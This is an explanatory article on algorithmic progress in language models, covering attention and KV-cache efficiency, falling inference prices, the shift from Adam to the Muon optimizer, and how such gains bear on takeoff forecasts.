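Each attention layer contains several heads, which are parallel attention calculations with their own queries, keys and values. Each head makes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, so a text twice as long takes four times as many.

In a dense model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers in each head, comparing a query with one earlier key takes 256 operations, and adding the corresponding value to the result takes another 256. Across all heads and layers, each earlier token adds about 2.6 million operations to generating the next one. The rest of the model has roughly 64 billion parameters in a standard layout and takes about 130 billion operations per token, however long the text is. Attention adds 8% to this at 4,096 tokens. It doubles the total at about 49,000 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens it takes 2.7 times as many operations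 as the rest of the model.

The other cost is memory. A model generates one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. Computing them again at every step would be wasteful, so the model stores them in a KV cache, whose size is

2 × layers × heads × width × bytes per number × tokens

The example needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 131,072 bytes, or about 344 GB, for one user's text. The first 2 is for keys and values, and the second is for the two bytes in each 16-bit number. The model's parameters take up about 129 GB and can serve many users at once.

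The model must also read the whole cache for every token it generates, and it performs only about one operation per byte read. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it would be idle most of the time. Counting operations alone therefore understates how long the model takes on long texts.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, gives each head its own queries but makes all heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache in the example 64-fold, to 5.4 GB, but makes the model somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. With eight sets for 64 heads, the cache takes 43 GB. The chip also spends less time waiting, because it uses each key it reads for eight queries.

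Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the keys and values instead. It multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix to get a short vector c, and stores only c. Each head i has its own matrix Wᵢ for recovering a key from c. The model doesn't have to recover every key, because

q · (Wᵢc) = (Wᵢᵀq) · c

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Rotary embeddings would interfere with this step because their rotation differs from token to token, so a small separate key holds the position. DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers for the vector c and 64 for the position key.

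| Method | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 64 heads | 16,384 | 344 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets | 2,048 | 43 GB |
| Latent attention, with DeepSeek-V3's sizes | 576 | 12 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 5.4 GB |

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes writes that grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the quality that multi-query attention lost, while keeping memory use low. Byrnes considers such methods for handling longer texts probably very important, but found no good way to quantify their importance.

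### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention but with less memory traffic. A straightforward implementation writes the table of all attention scores to the chip's main memory, then reads it back to turn the scores into weights. For 131,072 tokens, that table has 17 billion entries per head, or 34 GB at 16 bits each.

FlashAttention processes keys and values in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. The weights have to add up to one, so each weight depends on every score. To compute the result without having all the scores at once, the program keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of e^(score − m), and the sum of the values weighted by e^(score − m). If a new block contains a larger score m′, the program multiplies both sums by e^(m − m′) before adding the block. At the end, it divides the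 second sum by the first.

According to Byrnes, the original version made some training set-ups about three times as fast, and sped up others by less.

### Reading only part of the text

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons by letting each token look at only some of the earlier ones. The hard part is choosing them. DeepSeek's V3.2 model used a small additional network, called an indexer, to make the choice. *DeepSeek-V4* also compresses the text first. In about half of the layers of V4-Pro, attention works as follows:

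1. The model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using learned weights.
2. The indexer gives each entry a quick score for its relevance to the current token.
3. The model keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to them.
4. It also attends to the latest 128 tokens without compression, since nearby words usually matter most.

The other layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, a token attends to about 7,900 entries in these layers and 1,150 in the rest. The indexer still has to score 250,000 entries, so the work for the whole text grows with the square of its length, but each comparison takes much less compute.

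With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The saving in operations depends on the length of the text. V4-Pro activates about a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it probably needs more operations for a short prompt.

DeepSeek also puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of one for grouped-query attention with eight sets of 128-number keys and values. The published settings of the smaller V4-Flash show where this roughly 50-fold saving comes from. Using a single 512-number entry as both key and value shrinks the cache by a factor of 4. Merging tokens shrinks it by a further factor of about 7.8 on average, and storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 by another factor of 1.8. The indexer's keys reduce the total saving by about a tenth. The reduction therefore came mostly from changing what the model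 stores, and less from lower precision.

Any loss of quality from these changes is harder to measure. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (68.3 against 65.5), and on LongBench-V2, a test with long texts (44.7 against 40.2). It did worse on the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9). V4-Flash also had fewer parameters, newer data and a different optimizer, so these scores don't isolate the effect of its attention. They do show that a model with a very small cache can still perform well.

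Within months, its successor reduced the cache by about another factor of four, mainly through two changes described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Several layers share one set of compressed entries, and sometimes the choice of which entries to read, and the model stores the entries in 4 bits. The lower precision can account for roughly a factor of two, which leaves about another factor of two for the new structure. The cache for distant text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens, compared with 328 GB for the 80-layer example with grouped queries. DeepSeek reports only marginal harm from the lower precision.

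V4.1-Flash also uses less compute to process prompts. The upper half of its layers takes its compressed entries from the output of the lower half, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. This is useful for agents, which process far more text than they generate.

Some of the savings came from accepting small errors. When a user returns to an earlier conversation, V4 can rebuild the cache of recent tokens exactly by reprocessing 128 tokens for each layer, or about 5,500 tokens in V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash reprocesses only a single 128-token window, which gives an approximate result. DeepSeek reports that the harm is negligible. Together with the smaller cache entries, this cuts the data kept on disk or in the host computer's memory to an eighth.

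### Replacing most attention layers

Linear attention goes further and removes the growing cache. It leaves out the softmax and keeps one matrix S per head, which it updates with each token:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, and the output is S_t q_t

Multiplying this out gives the sum of all earlier values, each weighted by k · q, so the matrix replaces the list of keys and values. In the 80-layer example, the matrices would take about a million numbers per layer, however long the text is. An ordinary cache exceeds that size after 64 tokens, and a grouped-query cache after 512. Total computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

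A fixed-size matrix cannot hold every detail of a long text, and new entries interfere with old ones. Newer versions therefore let old content fade, and many subtract what the matrix already returns for a key before writing the new value. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state that fades at a rate depending on the input. These layers still tend to be worse than ordinary attention at retrieving an exact name or number from far back in the text, so hybrid models keep some ordinary attention layers.

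Kimi K3 is such a hybrid, and its cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. Moonshot had tried the approach in 2025 in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, and reported that it got better results than a full-attention model trained in the same way and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses three linear layers for each attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron-H keeps attention in only about 8% of its layers, and Nvidia reported that it runs up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size and accuracy.

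The recurrent networks that transformers replaced were built around a running summary of fixed size. As with mixture-of-experts models, researchers made an older idea work in a new setting. The speed gains are mostly for long texts, which few people processed with language models in 2017, so the idea also became more useful as more people began to do so.

### The falling price of a given capability

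Prices give a broader view of inference efficiency, though they also reflect hardware and profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then fitted

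log(price) = a + b · logit(score) + c · t

where t is time and logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). The coefficient c gives the rate at which the price of a fixed score changes. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
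| Open-weight models, after hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Open-weight models help to separate the effect of better technology on prices from the effect of changing profit margins. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. The last row excludes the effect of falling chip costs, leaving the study's main estimate of about 3× a year for algorithms. The 90% intervals run from about 1.4× to 8×.

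The hardware correction may be slightly too large. The study divides by 1.43 on the assumption that the same performance costs 30% less each year. The source it cites says performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and leave around 3.6×. The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, including those that earlier models beat, the price fell only 1.2× a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. The researchers suggest that many developers were optimizing for other things, such as speed. The 3× figure therefore describes the cheapest models at a given level of performance, and the typical model improved more slowly.

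The remainder is also algorithmic only in a broad sense, since it includes better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Byrnes considers distillation the main explanation for the 3×. As developers spend more on training their largest models, the small models that learn from them improve too and soon reach scores that used to require a bigger model. If that is right, part of the fall in price came from growing training budgets, and attributing it all to new methods would again count scale-dependent gains as new ideas.

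Later data show an even faster fall in cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI analysis of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on the price per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance.

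The 13× includes changes in hardware and margins. Dividing by 1.3 to 1.43 for hardware leaves 9× to 10×. If margins shrank as quickly as the gap between the first two rows of the table suggests, about 4× to 9× would remain. This range is rough because the correction for margins comes from an earlier period and differs greatly between the two benchmarks. Some companies may also have sold below cost.

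The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye report that the price falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year after two years. Fishing-out could produce this pattern if the easiest savings at each level came first. The pattern could also arise because companies can charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up, which is the explanation Roodman and Bye suggest. Price data alone can't distinguish between the two.

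The latest attention methods probably account for little of the fall in price. Science questions and competition problems are short, and although the reasoning that follows can run to thousands of tokens, the largest savings appear only in much longer texts. Price trends on these benchmarks and the shrinking cache are therefore mostly evidence of separate improvements.

Still, the price study estimates that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark grew 3× to 18× a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall.

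### Whether these gains count as algorithmic progress

The usual training measures don't capture most of these gains. The formula C = 6ND has no term for text length, so attention that uses less compute or a smaller cache does not change the result. A method that saves memory but slightly increases loss, such as grouped-query attention, would even have a compute-equivalent gain below one.

Leaving out inference efficiency may be reasonable if the question is how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given loss. But it is a serious gap in models of takeoff, which depend on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines compute in such a model as inference compute and treats efficiency gains like growth in the number of automated researchers.

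Shrinking the cache can directly increase the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run. Suppose a laboratory has 10 terabytes of memory for caches, and each AI researcher works with 131,072 tokens of notes and code. With separate keys and values for each of 64 heads, the memory holds caches for 29 researchers. With eight shared sets of keys and values, it holds caches for 232. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, it would hold caches for about 85,000, although the chips would run out of computing capacity long before that.

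More efficient inference also makes training more efficient. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, and generating them can take much of the compute. A laboratory that generates them with less compute can train on more tasks with the same chips. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, inference efficiency and training efficiency become harder to distinguish.

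Long contexts have a benefit that efficiency measures do not capture. An agent that can keep a large codebase and a record of its work in context may complete tasks that it would otherwise fail. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the quadratic growth of attention computation with context length as a fundamental limit on how much models can gain from longer reasoning. If so, more efficient attention raises capability as well as reducing computation.

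But running more AI researchers may not produce proportionally more research. In Tadepalli's model, tasks that AI cannot yet do eventually hold back the rest, so a takeoff requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could limit progress no matter how many AI researchers the chips can run.

On balance, estimates of algorithmic progress that feed into takeoff models should include inference gains, once analysts have removed the effects of hardware, margins and larger training budgets. Analysts should estimate these gains separately from gains in training efficiency, because the two can grow at different rates. This does not settle how including inference gains changes the returns parameter.

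### Which gains have a ceiling

Byrnes argues that many of these gains cannot continue indefinitely, because a chip cannot do useful work more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that this kind of engineering might make a careless early implementation 20 times as efficient, and might make one that engineers have already worked on for months perhaps three times as efficient. An exponential trend that reaches 1,000× after six years would need some other source.

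| Kind of gain | Limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the chip's capacity | 100% | 2.5×, starting from 40% |
| Number precision | 1 bit | 4×, starting from 4 bits |
| Attention arithmetic in long texts | No extra cost for length | About 1.25× for V4.1-Flash at a million tokens |
| Cache size | The point where other costs dominate | Depends on the model and its use |
| Operations needed for a given task | None known | Unknown |

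The third row follows from a comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Extending the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the model's arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter, when lower-precision operations count for less. Eliminating this increase would cut the arithmetic per token at a million tokens by just 20%. The extra arithmetic for longer texts is therefore close to a solved problem at current lengths. It would become important again at 100 million tokens, so the ceiling on further savings depends on what people want models to do.

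Cache size has a less definite limit. Shrinking the cache stops helping once memory no longer limits how many requests the chips can serve or how fast they generate text. In the 10-terabyte example, going from 344 GB to 43 GB per researcher would probably increase the number of researchers served almost in proportion, but much of the later reduction would bring no benefit.

The last row is different because no physical constant fixes how many operations a task requires. Smaller models that match older large ones, greater expert sparsity and shorter reasoning all reduce that number. Each task surely has some minimum, since a model needs parameters to store knowledge, but nobody has shown how close current models are to it. These gains could continue for a long time, or become much harder to find well before any theoretical limit.

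Engineering gains can also recur without producing cumulative progress. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then gets back to 60%. Counting the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and then multiplying by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. Lower precision raises a similar problem when the saving depends on new chips that support it. *DeepSeek-V4* stores most of its expert parameters in 4 bits, but on existing hardware the relevant operations have no higher peak speed than with 8 bits, so for now the saving is mainly in memory.

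During a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, less of this work would be needed because nobody would have to adapt software to new hardware. But the remaining gains from utilization and precision would be available only once. Even if every chip could exploit both fully, the combined gain would be 10× (the product of the first two rows of the table), or a little over three doublings.

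## Optimizers from Adam to Muon

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. For nearly a decade, most developers of language models used Adam or its variant AdamW, while researchers proposed many replacements that were rarely adopted. Since 2025, the developers of several very large models have switched to a newer optimizer called Muon. The long period without a widely adopted replacement looks like a sign of fishing-out, although the switch to Muon suggests that there were still good ideas to find. But estimates of how much training compute Muon saves range from half to almost none.

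### What an optimizer does

After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient g, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter w a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, developers usually replace g with a running sum of recent gradients, called momentum, which smooths out the differences between batches:

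m ← μ · m + g, then w ← w − η · m

SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD changes the first 10,000 times as fast, so a learning rate low enough to keep it stable leaves the other almost fixed. Adam, from 2014, corrects for this by tracking the typical size of each parameter's gradient:

- m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
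- v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formulas omit a small correction for the first steps. In the example, m/√v is close to one for both parameters, so both move by about η. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly, by ηλw, at each step.

This scaling seems to suit language models particularly well. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reviews several explanations. One is that most words are rare, and the loss on rare words falls much more slowly with SGD than with Adam. Another is that the loss is much more sensitive to some of a transformer's layers than to others. Until about 2018, researchers mostly preferred SGD with momentum because it gave better accuracy on new data, and they used Adam for quick comparisons. Transformers changed that, because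 researchers reported that SGD could not train them at all.

### How much better Adam is than SGD

That result depends on the batch size. Srećković and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. SGD with momentum came close to Adam with batches of 64 short sequences (about 33,000 tokens), but did much worse with batches of 1,024. In a longer run with a billion parameters and about 16,000 tokens per batch, SGD beat Adam. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, also from 2025, reports that well-tuned SGD is competitive at small batch sizes even without momentum.

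Developers of large models can't use such small batches. A batch is the text that many chips process in parallel before the next update, so a small batch leaves most of them idle. Nvidia's recent optimizer experiments used a standard batch of 25 million tokens, about 1,500 times as large as the batch in the billion-parameter SGD run. Up to a point, larger batches help Adam make more progress per step, but they hardly help SGD. Much of Adam's value therefore comes from letting developers spread a training run over more chips, which saves time more than compute.

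Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the choice of optimizer gives a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2×. They also trained transformers of different sizes with SGD and found almost the same scaling exponent as with AdamW, so by this test the gain does not grow with compute. But they used batches of 128 sequences with 128 tokens each, again about 16,000 tokens, and found it nearly impossible to scale SGD to larger batches. They therefore compared the optimizers under the conditions in which SGD does best. The result supports the view that Adam's advantage is constant at small batch sizes, but it is little evidence about the batch sizes that large models need.

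In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Morwani and colleagues looked for the source of Adam's advantage. According to Srećković and colleagues, Zhao's team found that Adam-like optimizers work well over a wide range of settings, while SGD needs careful tuning. Applying Adam's scaling only to the normalization layers and the final layer closed most of the gap. None of the alternatives they tested converged faster than AdamW.

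### Why claimed successors failed

Many researchers claimed to have beaten AdamW in those years. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) lists ten optimizers with their claimed speedups, nine of which are 2× or more. Almost no large developer adopted any of these optimizers, and the paper explains why the claims were unreliable.

Weak baselines were the main problem. Papers on at least five of the ten optimizers compared them with AdamW run at the settings published for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate makes AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, which is as large a gain as most of the papers claimed. Using identical settings for both optimizers does not make the test fair either. Lion, which Google researchers found by automated search, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

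Short runs also misled researchers. The loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so an optimizer that is ahead halfway through may be behind at the end. Most of the tests also used small models and only about 20 tokens per parameter, far below current practice.

Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed 2× speedup, shows how subtle the errors can be. Its developers tuned the learning rate of the AdamW baseline, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup over AdamW for models below half a billion parameters.

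The AlgoPerf competition, a careful comparison of optimizers across a range of training tasks, nevertheless found improvements (Kasimbeg et al., 2025). Muon combines the two kinds of method that, according to Wen and colleagues, beat AdamW in the competition: treating a layer's parameters as a matrix, and reducing noise in the updates, for example with Nesterov momentum.

### How Muon works

Adam scales the update to each weight separately, while Muon works on the update to a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, which splits it into directions. Each direction responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output, and the singular values in Σ give the strength of each direction. In a typical update, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon makes all of them about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

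Computing U, Σ and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon approximates the result with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication:

1. Add the new gradient matrix G to the momentum: M ← 0.95 · M + G.
2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds one. Call the result X.
3. Repeat five times: X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
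4. Update the weights: W ← W − η · X.

Each repetition leaves the directions unchanged and turns every singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. Five repetitions turn 0.5 into 0.77 and 0.01 into 0.70, so a direction that was 50 times as strong as another ends up only 1.1 times as strong. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that ten repetitions equalize the directions more accurately but do not produce a better model.

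Muon updates only the matrices inside the model, while AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization scales. Muon stores one running value per parameter where AdamW stores two, so it saves some memory, but each step requires more arithmetic.

The central idea was not new in 2024. An optimizer called Shampoo, from 2018, rescales the rows and columns of the gradient matrix using running statistics about how they vary together. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out that if one removes the running averages from Shampoo, its update becomes exactly the one that Muon approximates:

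(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

SOAP, a more recent descendant of Shampoo, uses those statistics to rotate the gradient into a basis where its rows and columns are roughly independent, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. It needs much more memory than AdamW. Muon gets a similar effect without storing any statistics, which made the old idea practical for large models.

### From a speedrun to trillion-parameter models

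Jordan, Jin and colleagues (*Muon*, 2024) developed the Muon optimizer for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35. The contest also documents research cost.

At first the advantage shrank when Moonshot trained larger models on more text. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to weights that kept growing until they exceeded the accurate range of the 16-bit number format. They added AdamW's weight decay. They also found that Muon changes the entries of large matrices too little. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change is 1/√max(A, B), or only 0.008 when the longer side has 16,384 entries. The corrected rule is

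W ← W − η · (0.2 · √max(A, B) · X + λW)

This makes the typical change about 0.2 for every matrix, similar to AdamW's, so developers can keep the learning rate they tuned for AdamW. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Larger models soon followed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as models trained with Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. DeepSeek kept Moonshot's rule almost unchanged, with a constant of 0.18 instead of 0.2 according to *MeqMuon* (2026). All these developers publish their model weights, but the companies behind the strongest closed models generally do not disclose which optimizer they use. No published work has used SOAP at this scale, and the largest SOAP runs that Khona and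 colleagues describe trained a model with 30 billion parameters.

Adoption is meaningful evidence, because a developer who chooses the wrong optimizer could waste a very expensive training run. But it does not show how large the gain is, since a developer might prefer Muon for its lower memory use or more stable training.

### Twofold savings or 10%

The claim that Muon halves the compute needed for training comes from Liu and colleagues. They trained five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 9 billion to 39 billion tokens. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, which should, if anything, favour AdamW. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute, a gain of 1.9×.

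The fitted curves in the paper already hint that the gain declines with scale:

- Muon: loss = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)
- AdamW: loss = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

The equations give realistic losses if C is in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (one petaflop per second for a day). AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so the gain shrinks from about 2.2× at the smallest model's budget to 2.0× at the largest model's, and to 1.5× when extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOP. The exponents are so close that rounding alone could put the last figure anywhere from 1.2× to 1.8×.

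Wen and colleagues found much smaller gains. They compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. The tuning had three phases:

1. On six combinations of model size and text, they changed one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. For AdamW, the search covered eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.
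2. On six further combinations, they tuned only the settings whose best value had changed with scale.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

They defined the speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. No optimizer exceeded 1.4×. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Kron, had speedups of about 1.3× on models of up to 520 million parameters, but at 1.2 billion Muon and SOAP had speedups of only about 1.1×. At that size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ten benchmarks, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, the researchers predicted Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

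Better tuning of AdamW probably explains part of the disagreement, and batch size may explain another part. Moonshot's batches ranged from 0.8 million to 2.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues' example of a tuned AdamW run used 0.5 million. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon uses data more efficiently than AdamW at large batch sizes. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two improved versions of Adam above Muon, but its most carefully tuned runs used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch.

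Moonshot's larger test is less conclusive than it looks. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval, while an identical model trained with AdamW scored 29.3. The two models were almost equal on MMLU (60.4 and 60.2), and the AdamW model led by two points on the reasoning test BBH. The researchers also made this comparison partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum, and Wen and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

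### Evidence from larger models and larger batches

The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters has not held up well. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. They used Moonshot's method to transfer AdamW's learning rate to Muon. The table shows benchmark scores by batch size.

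| Test | AdamW, 25M tokens | Muon, 25M tokens | Muon, 50M tokens | Muon, 75M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Programming average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

Muon matched or beat AdamW at equal batch size and still did about as well with batches three times as large. A run with 75 million tokens per batch needs roughly a third as many steps, so a developer with enough chips could finish it much sooner. Compute-equivalent gain does not capture this benefit.

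On a larger model with 72 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, Muon with double the batch size beat AdamW by 4.5 points in programming but lost by 3.3 in mathematics. Nvidia did not tune each optimizer as thoroughly as Wen and colleagues did, and the scores cannot be converted into a compute saving. But the results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage disappears at a few billion parameters.

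Large batches matter especially for mixture-of-experts models. Each expert in the 30-billion-parameter model receives only 6/128 of the tokens, or about 1.2 million from a batch of 25 million. Attention layers and other shared parts process the whole batch, so the optimizer has to use a large batch well. An optimizer that works well with large batches probably became more valuable as developers adopted sparser models and larger clusters.

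The extra arithmetic reduces Muon's net gain by an amount that depends on model size and software quality. Liu and colleagues report that the optimizer step usually takes 1–3% as long as the rest of the computation. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a 405-billion-parameter model but says the overhead is likely to be higher in practice, because existing programs repeat some work on several chips. On very small models, the overhead can cancel the gain. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that the optimizer took more than half of the training time in a standard implementation, and that AdamW beat Muon on language when measured by elapsed time.

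The advantage of a lower loss may also not last through later training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, and that this reversal comes sooner for larger models. The choice of optimizer for fine-tuning matters too. Liu and colleagues got 55.7 on MMLU when they used Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning, 52.0 with AdamW for both, and 50.2 when they fine-tuned the Muon model with AdamW.

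A gain between 1.1× and 2× seems likely for large models, with the higher values more plausible at large batch sizes. It is unclear whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) argues from a simplified theoretical model that Muon should have a steeper scaling curve than competing optimizers, the opposite of what Moonshot's fits suggest.

### Why nothing replaced Adam for so long

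One explanation is that few better optimizers existed, and the tuned results partly support it. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, optimizers that scale each parameter separately averaged less than a 1.2× speedup over AdamW, so years of work on that family produced little. The matrix-based optimizers all reached about 1.3× on small models despite their different update rules, which suggests they capture the same improvement.

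The other explanation is that improvements existed but nobody could recognize them. If a badly chosen learning rate can halve an optimizer's speed, a new optimizer that is 1.2 times as fast as the baseline may appear 2.4 times as fast when the baseline is badly tuned, or only 0.6 times as fast when the new optimizer is. Developers who had seen many claims of a 2× speedup fail had good reason to ignore the next one. Researchers kept proposing new optimizers, but they lacked a test that others trusted.

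The history of the successful ideas favours this second explanation. A version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum dates from 2016, and neither Muon nor SOAP was significantly faster than that version at 1.2 billion parameters. Shampoo appeared in 2018. Both were available for most of the period when the field seemed to have run out of ideas. Shampoo also needed years of engineering before it could run efficiently on many chips, much as mixture-of-experts models did.

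Muon's success therefore shows that a long period without adopted improvements is weak evidence of an exhausted field, but not that further improvements are easy to find. Even a 2× gain between 2017 and 2025 amounts to 9% a year, and a 1.1× gain to about 1% a year. Both are small compared with the estimates for sparse models or better data.

Work on optimizers since 2024 may show fishing-out more directly. Khona and colleagues name ten variants of Muon, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites several more. In *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), one such variant, which changes the weight decay, at first appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52, but the factor fell to 1.03 after both versions were tuned separately. The models had at most 15 million active parameters, and the remaining advantage grew with model size, so the variant may help more at larger scales. If other variants also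 add little after separate tuning, most of the gain came from the original switch to Muon, and the larger amount of work since then has added little.

Smaller gains also take more work to verify, which adds to the research effort behind each improvement. A quick comparison can reveal a true 2× improvement, but to confirm one of 1.03×, Xin had to tune both methods separately and repeat the runs from different random starting points.

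## Gains from data and post-training compared with gains from model design

Researchers who compare optimizers or architectures usually keep the training text fixed so that losses are comparable. Developers, however, kept changing the text. When Patel and Han varied both the text and the model recipe, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes. Their models were small and dense, and the two gains may be closer in size at larger scales.

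### Millidge's argument

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute does not explain. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of algorithmic progress comes from better data. On this view, improvements such as QK-norm, fine-grained experts and Muon had a tiny effect by comparison. The main exception is reinforcement learning, though it also depends heavily on the choice of training tasks.

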